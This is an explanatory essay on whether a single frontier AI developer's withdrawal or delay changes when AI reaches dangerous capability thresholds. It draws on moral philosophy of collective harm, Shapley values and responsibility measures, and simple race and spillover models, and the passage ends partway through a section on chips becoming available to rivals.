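# Whether one developer's contribution decides if and when AI reaches a dangerous capability threshold

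## What it means for one developer to be pivotal

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. Several of them have published capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. In November 2026 one of these companies, Anthropic, said it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). People who study AI disagree about whether such a delay changes when AI anywhere reaches the next threshold, or whether other companies would reach it at nearly the same time anyway.

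### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of ability. Such companies work in broadly the same way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A model is a network of simple processing units, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the strengths of the connections between those units. The developer first gathers and cleans a vast amount of text, images and audio. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of these examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further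 on selected examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, they also reward correct answers. They then add software that lets the finished model plan, search the web and use other programs.

The inputs to AI progress are computation ("compute"), data, and algorithms, meaning training methods. Compute is the easiest to count. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why there are so few frontier developers. Since January 2025, a growing share of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models use more compute while they answer, and less from larger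 pretraining runs. A developer that postpones a pretraining run can therefore keep improving its existing models.

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less computation, so researchers often combine the two into one quantity, effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient raise effective compute ninefold. When effective compute grows by a steady factor each year, a proportional loss can be converted into a delay. Suppose the frontier grows ninefold every year and a threshold sits at a fixed level of effective compute. If losing one contributor left the whole frontier at a third of the level it would otherwise have had, the threshold would come six months later (log 3 / log 9 of a year).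 If the loss left the frontier a tenth lower, the delay would be about two and a half weeks. These estimates assume that the field keeps growing at its old rate and that nobody steps in to fill the gap, and much of the disagreement is about the second assumption.

### What a capability threshold is

Companies set a separate threshold for each danger. Anthropic's threshold for biology is an AI system that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, which a model meets if, among other things, it can carry out a whole attack by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace all its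 research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Crossing a capability threshold changes how a company handles a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level above that, it also requires safeguards during development. Models have begun to reach these levels. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking.

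Some thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, is based on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. A second company whose model gives that much help also crosses the threshold, even though the ability already exists. Crossing such a threshold therefore doesn't establish whether the developer changed when the ability first appeared.

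### Four questions about one threshold

A contribution is pivotal if, without it, AI would not have reached the threshold, or would have reached it materially later. The counterfactual delay is how much later AI would have reached the threshold without the contribution. Being pivotal is a stronger condition than being a cause. The company that trains the first model over a threshold caused that model to exist, but if a rival was a week behind, the company was hardly pivotal to the date. The claim that a contribution "made no difference" can mean several things, because four questions are often confused.

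Whether AI *ever* reaches a threshold depends partly on facts that no company controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a level at which AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computation and little human help. The paper adds that AI may never cross this level, because software alone may not produce such rapid gains with so little computation. In that case no developer is pivotal to it. If such gains are possible, one company's absence is unlikely to prevent their discovery forever while others keep looking. Its absence is more likely to keep AI below the threshold by delaying progress until a political ban takes effect. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI surpassing human intellectual capabilities, Common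 Dreams reported. If similar rules took hold worldwide, a delay that lasted until then would become permanent.

Most of the dispute is about when anyone first reaches the threshold. The date matters because safety work takes time, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* extends this point to a future in which AI systems do most of that work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of giving models the aims their makers intend. Six weeks is small by comparison. Changing the pace of progress today might not change the threshold date either. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among objections to slowing AI, the possibility that faster progress now forces slower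 progress later, in which case early effort would change the path of progress but leave the threshold date roughly the same.

Which developer reaches the threshold first can change even if the date hardly does. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay could reorder them. The order matters if some developers are more careful than others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether people can use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developer builds, and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI.

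A developer that doesn't affect when the capability is first reached can still increase the number of developers that have it. Clymer and colleagues point out that slower spread leaves more time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder. They also acknowledge that wider spread could strengthen defences against misuse and prevent power from becoming concentrated.

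An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Companies A, B and C are on course to reach some threshold in March, May and June.

| Case | Earliest arrival | First developer | Developers with the ability at the end of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | March | A | 3 |
| C withdraws | March | A | 2 |
| A withdraws; B and C work independently of it | May | B | 2 |
| A withdraws; B and C had been learning from A, and each now needs four more months | September | B | 0 |

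AI reaches the threshold in every row. In both of the last two rows, an observer would see a leader two months ahead of its nearest rival, but without A, AI would reach the threshold two months later in one row and six months later in the other. Estimating the delay therefore requires knowing how much the followers' progress depends on the leader, as well as the lag between developers.

### What a developer contributes

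A company contributes several kinds of resources to the field, and the effect of withdrawing them depends on the kind. Two developers cannot train on the same chip at the same time, for example, so if a company trains less, rivals may buy the chips it leaves on the market. The company's own models come later, but the field may lose less progress than the company does.

Research ideas work nearly the opposite way, since one idea can raise the effective compute of every developer that learns of it. Knowledge or ability that passes from one developer to others is called spillover. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists the ways it reaches Chinese companies. They can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that someone else has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for far less.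 Some knowledge also spreads through blog posts, espionage and talk at parties. When a company stops contributing ideas, the field may lose more than the company does, unless someone else was about to have the same ideas.

A developer's success also draws money and attention to AI. *AI Roundup 147* recounts that Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and that three years later, when Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on key benchmarks, OpenAI declared its own and shelved work on advertising and shopping to concentrate on ChatGPT. Rivals speed up when they see that something can be done, or that someone else is doing it better, which is known as the demonstration effect. Amodei concedes this about his own company, writing of the advantages of leading that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The effect is hard to reverse, because investors and engineers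 whom one company attracted to AI do not leave when that company slows down. A developer's early releases may therefore have changed the date of a threshold more than stopping now could.

### Three answers, and what would support them

One view is that any single developer is replaceable, because enough others are pursuing the same abilities with similar means that removing one would barely change when AI reaches the threshold. Anthropic drew on this view earlier in 2026 when it warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reported. Evidence for this view would include rivals reaching the same ability within weeks by their own methods, separate groups making the same discovery without contact, and the field's overall trend keeping its slope when a large developer stalled or left.

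Short lags alone are weaker evidence of replaceability than they seem. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it so closely. On those figures, about half of the apparent replaceability comes from copying and would fade if there were nobody ahead to copy.

The opposing answer is that a leader can be decisive, because it takes a large step that others would have taken much later, or because it sets the pace for the rest of the field. Evidence for this would include long gaps before anyone matched a result and sudden gains that trace back to one group's idea. The strongest evidence would be followers slowing down when the leader did. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, but that claim is about every American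 company slowing at once. If only one of them slowed, Chinese developers could follow the others, so a country can be decisive while each of its companies is replaceable.

On the remaining view, each contributor makes a small expected difference to the date. They may be certain to shift it slightly, or have a small chance of shifting it a lot, and the expected shift can be the same in both cases. For example, a one-in-fifty chance of causing a six-month delay equals an average delay of between three and four days. A small but certain effect would be the better description if progress is continuous, made of many small steps by many people. If a few large steps account for much of the progress, and nobody can tell in advance who will take the next one, a small chance of a large effect is the better description.

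This answer is the hardest to check against any one case, because nobody can tell exactly which day a threshold was crossed. When OpenAI announced its assessment of hacking ability in August 2026, it said it could not rule out the Critical level, which reflects the limits of its tests as much as the model's ability. A shift of four days would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Evidence for a small expected difference has to come from how the whole field's pace changes when its total compute, research and funding rise or fall.

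## When many contribute to one threshold: the philosophical arguments

Suppose that three AI developers, A, B and C, contribute 4, 3 and 2 units of progress in one year. They publish their methods and learn from each other, so the units add up to 9, and AI reaches a capability threshold by December if the total is at least 5. The field would still have 5 units without A, 6 without B and 7 without C. No developer is pivotal, although none could have reached the threshold alone. If the threshold is 6 instead, A becomes pivotal, because B and C together contribute only 5.

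Philosophers call the first case overdetermination, meaning that the contributions are more than enough and removing any one of them would not change the outcome. They have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using examples of rescue parties and shoppers. When these arguments are applied to AI, timing also matters, and the deadline in the example can hide a developer's effect on it. If all three developers work at a steady pace, the field reaches 5 units in just under seven months, but without A it needs the whole year. A is then unnecessary for reaching the threshold by December but still brings the date forward by more than five months.

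### Parfit on shares and sets of acts

A natural way to divide the credit is by work done, so that A, with four of the nine units, produced four-ninths of the result. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this the first of five "mistakes in moral mathematics" and gave two rescue cases against it. In the first, floodwater threatens a hundred trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere alone. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten, so on the share view the fifth person should join. The ten people elsewhere then die, although the miners would have been saved without the fifth person. In the second case, the mission needs all four of the people available, and one of them could instead save fifty people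 elsewhere. That person's share of the hundred is only twenty-five, so on the share view they should leave, and fifty more people die than if they had stayed.

Parfit's alternative is to compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't. On this test, each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, even though only a hundred lives are saved in total. Parfit did not see this as an objection, because each rescuer saves those lives with the others' help.

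The test gives an awkward result when an outcome is overdetermined. X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shot made a difference, so if only the effects of single acts count, neither X nor Y did anything wrong. Parfit thought this absurd. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. To keep bystanders out of the set, he defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

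With a threshold of 6, that group consists of A alone. With a threshold of 5, any two of the three developers form such a group, and the definition gives no way to choose between the pairs. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs four, and he added principles about what each person knows or believes about the size of the group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, reports that Parfit later admitted these principles exclude the acts he wanted to include. She also asks the more basic question of why someone whose act makes no difference to the harm belongs to the group that causes it.

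Parfit's principle for groups fits AI developers better than it fits most crowds, because people act wrongly under it only if they know the facts and believe that enough others will act. Frontier developers know that their rivals are working toward the same abilities. The word "harm" in the principle fits them less well, since a developer may believe its safeguards will hold once a model crosses the threshold.

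### A small chance of being decisive

Developers don't know exactly how much progress a threshold will take, so each can usually know at most its chance of being pivotal. Parfit thought it was another mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are very high or when people run the risk many times. If many reactors each had many components with a one-in-a-million daily chance of causing a catastrophic failure, and nuclear engineers ignored all of those chances, there would be a catastrophe fairly soon.

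In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) built a general argument on this idea. A butcher orders one crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home. No single purchase changed the order, not even the fiftieth, because the next customer's purchase would have become the fiftieth instead. If customers buy exactly 50, every purchase made a difference, because one fewer would have meant one crate fewer. For a customer who knows nothing about the day's total, there is a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, in which case the purchase causes the farm to raise 25 more chickens. The expected effect is one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't affect this result, since a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* units of harm always comes to one unit, which is also the average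 effect of a purchase.

The same reasoning works for the three developers. Suppose the threshold could be any whole number from 1 to 9, each equally likely. A is pivotal if it is 6 or more, B if it is 7 or more, and C if it is 8 or more. Their chances of being pivotal are therefore 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, the same as their shares of the work. A developer's share is thus the right estimate of the difference it can expect to make here, even though the share view was wrong about the rescues. This holds only if the developers don't know where the threshold lies and their contributions add up.

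Kagan allowed that a customer with reliable information could be an exception. Someone who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today also knows that one more purchase changes nothing. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued that people are often close to this position, because they know that supply chains contain slack. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being decisive to have an expected effect of one extra shirt. Given Richard's sales record, the chance that he sells exactly 18,001 shirts is far smaller than that. On this account, the distance between the likely total and the nearest tipping point matters most.

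If the developers learn that the threshold is no higher than 5, each one's chance of being pivotal falls to zero. If they learn instead that it is 6, 7, 8 or 9, each equally likely, the chances rise to 100% for A, 75% for B and 50% for C.

A buffer in AI is anything that offsets one developer's withdrawal before it slows the whole field, such as the sale of its chips to rivals. Replacing part of the lost contribution can be enough. If A withdraws its 4 units, B and C need to gain only one unit from A's chips and staff to reach a threshold of 6, but all four to reach a threshold of 9.

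In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replied that buffers move thresholds without removing them. If buffers spread the thresholds further apart, each act is less likely to trigger one, but the effect is usually larger when it does. People may also know that there is slack somewhere without knowing where the next threshold is. Budolfson had argued that the larger effect often fails to appear. Cattle ranchers, for instance, tend to raise as many animals as their budget allows, so a price change of one cent hardly affects the herd. Hedden answered that this is true of one season, but that over several years lower profits shrink some ranchers' budgets and lead others to invest in something else.

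Hedden conceded that philosophical argument alone cannot settle the matter, since the answer depends on what people know about the particular market. Budolfson's objection is strongest for a single engineer or a small start-up, whose absence the field could easily make up for, and weaker for a frontier developer. Slack that absorbs the purchase of one chicken in a national market may not absorb the loss of a company that does two-ninths of the work, and the long-run effect on investment that Hedden describes is also likely to be larger for such a company. An effect below the average can still matter. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, even an expected effect of about a hundredth of a chicken is enough to count against the purchase.

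### Thresholds without a sharp edge

Kagan's argument needs at least one act that changes the outcome, and Nefsky doubts that there always is one. In her main example, adapted from Parfit, a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but the last setting causes agony. Each torturer can claim that the pain would have been just as bad without their own turn of the dial.

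Kagan held that turns of a dial cannot together cause a victim pain unless at least one of them makes a difference to how the victim feels. If someone asks the victim at every setting whether it hurts, the answer is a confident "no" at the start and "yes" at the end. Somewhere in between, the answer must change, or at least become more hesitant, and the turn of the dial at that point has made a difference to how the victim feels. According to Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024), Nefsky found serious shortcomings in this argument but did not show that its conclusion is false.

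Hedden offered another argument that some single act must make the outcome worse. If each outcome were exactly as good as the one before it, the last would be exactly as good as the first, which it plainly isn't. But some philosophers think two outcomes can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A series of such steps could lead from a good outcome to a terrible one without any single step making things worse. Hedden therefore accepts that some collective problems have no triggering act. He argues that consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, can still condemn taking part in them, given a suitable theory of how to choose between options that are on a par.

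Many capability thresholds have blurred edges of this kind. Anthropic's threshold for biology depends on whether a model could "significantly" help someone with basic training, and probably no single research result turns insignificant help into significant help. But the help itself comes in degrees, such as how often a novice using the model would succeed. A contribution that raises this rate by a tenth of a percentage point makes an attack slightly more likely to work, even if no test could detect the change. An attack either succeeds or fails, so the contribution has a small chance of deciding the outcome. Nefsky's objection therefore gives little reason to think that a contribution to such a threshold had no effect. The objection is stronger for diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online.

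### Three measures of contribution

The simplest measure is the one Parfit used for the rescues. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines it as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. If reaching the threshold counts as 1 and missing it counts as 0, each developer's counterfactual difference is 1 if the developer is pivotal and 0 if it isn't. These differences need not add up to the total effect. With a threshold of 5 they add up to 0, although the three developers plainly brought about the result. With a threshold of 8 all three are pivotal, so the differences add up to 3, three times the total effect.

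The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives each participant a share of the credit, and the shares always add up to the whole. If the developers join one at a time, each one's value is the fraction of possible orders in which its arrival brings the total up to the threshold. Three developers can join in six orders. If the threshold is 6, B's arrival brings the total up to it in the order A-B-C, C's does in the order A-C-B, and A's does in the other four. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If the threshold is 5, the total always reaches it when the second developer joins, so each developer gets 1/3.

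Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act came to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. An act that is not a cause of the outcome gets 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one winning vote became decisive, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. When the threshold is 5, one other developer would have to withdraw before any given developer became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

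| Threshold | Counterfactual difference (A, B, C) | Sum of the differences | Shapley value (A, B, C) | Degree of responsibility (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |

None of the three measures tracks effort. With a threshold of 5, C scores the same as A for half the work. With a threshold of 7, C scores nothing, because no combination of developers needs C's 2 units to reach it. If the contributions were 49, 49 and 2 and the threshold were 51, any two developers would again suffice, and the one contributing 2 would have the same Shapley value and the same responsibility as the other two.

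The scores also depend on how the developers' efforts combine. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, stresses that an act can be a cause in one model of a situation and not in another, so people who disagree about causes may disagree about which model fits the world. The running example assumes that developers pool their progress. A race between developers who share nothing is more like another case that Chockler and Halpern discuss, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, with a responsibility of 1/2, and Billy's has none. A developer that crosses a threshold just ahead of an independent rival would likewise be the cause, with the same responsibility as Suzy.

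The counterfactual difference is the right measure for deciding what to do. In Parfit's first rescue, the fifth person's Shapley value at the mine is twenty lives, so someone who maximised Shapley value would repeat the mistake Parfit described. The calculation can avoid this by treating the other four as part of the circumstances, since they will go anyway, but then the Shapley value is just the counterfactual difference. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the Shapley value as the correct way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. That is more plausible when people are all still undecided and choose together, which rival developers seldom do.

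The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a bill or a prize. As the EA Forum's *Shapley values* notes, it gives equal credit for equal contributions and avoids counting the same impact twice. Suppose a government wanted the three developers to pay for the defences society needs once AI passes the threshold. If the government charged each developer by counterfactual difference, it would collect nothing if the threshold was 5 and three times the cost if the threshold was 8. Charges based on Shapley values would cover the cost exactly.

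The third measure is more useful for judging whom to hold responsible, since a developer does not escape responsibility merely because a rival was also doing enough. Chockler and Halpern also define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what the agent knew or ought to have known. If the developers thought thresholds of 5 and 6 equally likely, A's degree of blame is 3/4 and that of B and C is 1/2, while the expected counterfactual difference is 1/2 for A and zero for the other two. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and a moral judgement needs both.

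### "If I don't, someone else will"

AI companies have explained why they keep building by arguing that others would build the technology anyway. This kind of argument is sound in some situations. Parfit describes a person who can save either J's life or K's arm and knows that someone else will certainly save J if they don't. The person should save K's arm. The argument can also hold for harms. According to *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), if everyone else is certain to bring about a collective harm whatever one person does, it is pointless for that person to refuse to take part, and the fault lies with the others.

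These cases rest on the strong assumptions that the others are certain to act and that they would bring about the same result at the same time. If a rival would take six months longer, the developer is responsible for the threshold being reached six months sooner. The cases also assume that the developer's choice does not affect what the others do. With a threshold of 5, A's withdrawal alone changes nothing, but if it has a one-in-four chance of leading C to withdraw too, it has a one-in-four chance of keeping AI below the threshold. A's counterfactual difference includes the effect of its example on the others. That effect can also count against restraint, if a withdrawal spurs rivals to work faster.

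Two more of Parfit's cases help distinguish good uses of the argument from bad ones. In both, X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will kill painfully within minutes, and Y then kills the victim painlessly. In the first case, Y does this because it is the only way to save another person, and would not have harmed the victim if X hadn't used the poison. Parfit concludes that Y acts rightly and that X alone is the murderer. In the second case, the victim would have been safe only if both X and Y had acted differently, and both act wrongly. A developer resembles the first Y if it joins the race only because others are racing and does some separate good by taking part. It resembles the second if it would carry on even if all its rivals stopped.

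Some philosophers look for reasons that don't depend on making a difference. Nefsky discusses Christopher Kutz's proposal that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share accountability for what the project causes. Rival developers have no joint project in that sense, just as drivers have no joint project of polluting the air. Nefsky also considers the idea that it is unfair to leave restraint to others, and argues that neither fairness nor participation can provide a reason unless the act could play a significant part in causing the outcome. Katz, writing about consumers who buy from wrongdoers, argues that a purchase contributes causally to a harm even when the harm is massively overdetermined. The difficulty is that a consumer's contribution is so small. A frontier developer's is much larger, so it meets Nefsky's condition more easily.

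With a threshold of 5, all three developers can use the argument at once, and each would be right about its own withdrawal. But if any two withdrew together, the third would have at most 4 units and AI would not reach the threshold that year. Parfit held that a person who has chosen the best act available to one individual may still have failed to do what they ought, because they should have persuaded a group to do something better if they could. On this view, "someone else will" may justify a developer in carrying on alone, but it does not justify failing to seek an agreement if there is a real chance that a rival would accept one.

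## Models of how much one developer changes the date

Converting an argument about replaceability into a number of months requires a model of how developers' efforts combine. Developers might add to one shared stock of progress, race separately, or depend on rare insights that one developer finds and the others copy. To compare these possibilities, suppose that four equal developers make up the whole field and one of them stops. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real company.

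### Pooled progress

Suppose everyone's work adds to one stock, such as the field's effective compute. The stock grows by a factor *G* each year, and AI reaches the threshold when the stock reaches a fixed level. If the stock suddenly loses a share *s*, the field needs *t* extra years to make up the loss, where (1 − *s*) × *G*^*t* = 1. The delay is therefore ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*G*) years, however far away the threshold is. With *s* = 25% and *G* = 9, this is about 1.6 months. With *G* = 3, it is about 3.1 months because a slower-growing field takes longer to recover.

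A one-off loss fits a question about the past, such as where the field would be if a developer had never existed. When a developer stops today, its rivals keep what they have already learned from it, so the main effect is on later progress. Suppose its exit cuts the field's rate of progress to (1 − *s*)^*p* of what it was, where *p* measures how strongly the pace depends on the total amount of work. Losing a quarter of the work then slows progress by a quarter at *p* = 1, but by only 13% at *p* = 0.5, perhaps because the developers had been duplicating one another's experiments. If the threshold was two years away, the delay is 8 months at *p* = 1 and 3.7 months at *p* = 0.5. If the field also lost a quarter of its existing stock, it would have to make up that loss at the slower pace, and the delays would be 10 and 5.5 months.

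A temporary pause delays the threshold much less. If a developer with a quarter of the field's inputs stopped all work for six weeks and then resumed at its old pace, the threshold would arrive a week and a half later at *p* = 1 and about six days later at *p* = 0.5.

These figures assume that progress would otherwise be steady. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models accelerating progress, covering the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research (*p* = 0.5), and the available compute doubles every six months. If a lab halves the share of its compute that it gives to research, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The steady-progress formula would give 25.5 months. The delay is shorter in Gan's model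 because the supply of chips keeps growing, so a lab that slows down has more chips by the time it reaches each later level of capability. Applying Gan's equation to the field of four developers, with the threshold two years away, cuts the delay from 3.7 months to 1.9.

### Separate races

If the developers share nothing, the first to reach the threshold sets the date. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models competition between firms for an invention in this way. Each firm's waiting time is exponential, meaning its chance of succeeding in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. The firms' chances add up, so the average time to the first success is one firm's average divided by the number of firms. If each of the four developers would need two years on average, the first would reach the threshold after an average of 6 months. With three developers, the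 average is 8 months, so one developer's exit delays the date by an expected 2 months.

The two-month delay is an average, combining a 3/4 chance of no delay with a 1/4 chance of a delay that averages 8 months. The exit changes nothing if one of the other three developers would have come first anyway. Otherwise, the other three still need 8 months on average after the date when the missing developer would have succeeded, since under this assumption their past work brings them no closer to success.

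Each developer should use the 2-month figure when deciding whether to join the race. Once the race is over, the winner will have brought the date forward by 8 months on average, and the other three will not have changed it. All four had the same prospects at the start, but someone who studies only the winner will conclude that a single developer can be decisive, and someone who studies only the losers that developers are replaceable.

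If the developers are unequal, the expected delay is still the chance that the missing one would have won, multiplied by the average further wait until one of the others reaches the threshold. Suppose one developer needs a year on average and the other three still need two years each. The fast developer wins 2/5 of the time, and its exit delays the threshold by an average of 3.2 months. The exit of one of the slower developers delays it by an average of 1.2 months.

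The exponential assumption produces long gaps between developers. If all four were instead certain to arrive within the same six months, with every date equally likely, the first would lead the second by about five weeks on average. One developer's exit would then delay the first arrival by only nine days on average. The spread of arrival dates therefore matters as much as the number of developers.

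Exponential waiting times also mean that no developer is ahead until one succeeds. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* examines races in which firms can build up a lead. In one example, even a tiny lead can deter a follower that cannot leapfrog the leader. If the research has several stages, the follower can still overtake the leader, and competition continues. A leader that keeps others out of the race looks less replaceable than it is, because some of them would enter if it left.

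### Rare insights with copying

AI developers do learn from each other, and some advances are much harder to find than to copy. Suppose the threshold depends on one insight, which each of the four developers would need two years on average to find alone but could copy from another in three months. Someone finds it after 6 months on average, as in the separate races, and without the finder the others would have needed another 8 months on average. With copying, the next developer reaches the threshold only about 2.5 months after the finder. This average is below three months because a rival sometimes finds the insight independently before it has finished copying. The finder's absence would therefore have delayed the threshold by more than three times the observed lag.

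If the threshold requires four such insights, one after another, and developers can copy each one immediately, four developers need 24 months on average and three need 32. The expected delay is 8 months, the same as for pooled progress at *p* = 1. But here a developer has a 32% chance of finding none of the four, in which case its absence would have changed nothing. Each insight it does find brings the threshold forward by 8 months on average. With 24 insights, each taking a sixth as long to find, the expected delay would still be 8 months, but the chance of finding none would be only 0.1%.

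| Illustration | Average time with four developers | With three | Expected delay from one exit | Chance that the exit changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled progress, *p* = 1 | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months | 0 |
| Separate races | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months | 75% |
| Four insights, copied at once | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months | 32% |
| Twenty-four insights, copied at once | 24 months | 32 months | 8 months | 0.1% |

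In every row, losing one developer in four makes the average wait a third longer. The expected delay in these examples is therefore the same whether progress is lumpy or continuous, as long as the developers' chances add up. How evenly the influence is spread among the developers does depend on which kind of progress it is.

### Why the observed lag can be too short

If developers progress independently, the lag between the winner and the runner-up equals the delay that the winner's absence would have caused, because the runner-up would have arrived on the same day anyway. This no longer holds if the runner-up's progress depends partly on knowledge from the winner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower, adds a term to the follower's progress for knowledge that reaches it from the leading frontier. Such a follower may stay close to the leader without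 being able to match its pace alone.

A simple model shows that a leader's exit can delay the threshold by much longer than the follower's lag. Suppose a leader advances one unit a month and its only follower would manage half a unit alone. Each month the follower also closes a quarter of the gap by copying. The gap settles at two units, where copying adds the half unit that the follower lacks, so observers see a steady lag of two months. If the leader stops when it is a year from the threshold, the follower needs about three months to reach the leader's last position and, with nobody left to copy, another 24 months to cover the remaining 12 units. AI reaches the threshold about 15 months later than if the leader had continued.

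In a second case, the follower can manage nine-tenths of a unit alone and closes only a twentieth of the gap each month. The lag again settles at two months, but the leader's exit delays the threshold by only 3.4 months. The 15-month delay in the first case also depends on there being only one leader. If a second developer is level with the leader, the follower can copy that developer instead, and the leader's exit causes a much shorter delay.

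Spillovers could matter even more once AI systems speed up AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario with competing blocs in which advances lead to further advances. Within any one bloc, each advance leads on average to less than one more, so the process would die out. Exchange between the leading blocs raises the average to about 1.15, which is enough for progress to sustain itself. In this scenario, cutting off one leading bloc could end the acceleration rather than delay it. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how real blocs behave.

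The demonstration effect is another reason the lag can be too short. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models firms that don't know how hard a project is. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm is less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, which can shorten its own expected time to the discovery. In *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms grow more pessimistic when no success comes, cut their spending and may leave the race.

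The three remaining developers in the separate race might think there is an even chance that their approach cannot work at all. If it can work, each would need two years on average. After 8 months without success, the chance that it works has fallen to 27%, and after 16 months to 12%. Many investors would have stopped funding them by then. If the fourth developer had stayed and succeeded early, the others would have known that the approach works and could have raised money to follow it. If they then caught up quickly, an observer would be measuring how fast they work when they know it can be done.

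### Why the observed lag can be too long

When a developer stops, its chips, staff and customers become available to rivals. Parekh, in *AI*, covered a deal that let Anthropic use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre. While the centre was training xAI's Grok models, it reportedly achieved 11% of the chips' theoretical output, compared with over 40% at other developers. If a developer this inefficient handed all its chips to a more efficient rival, the field could progress faster.

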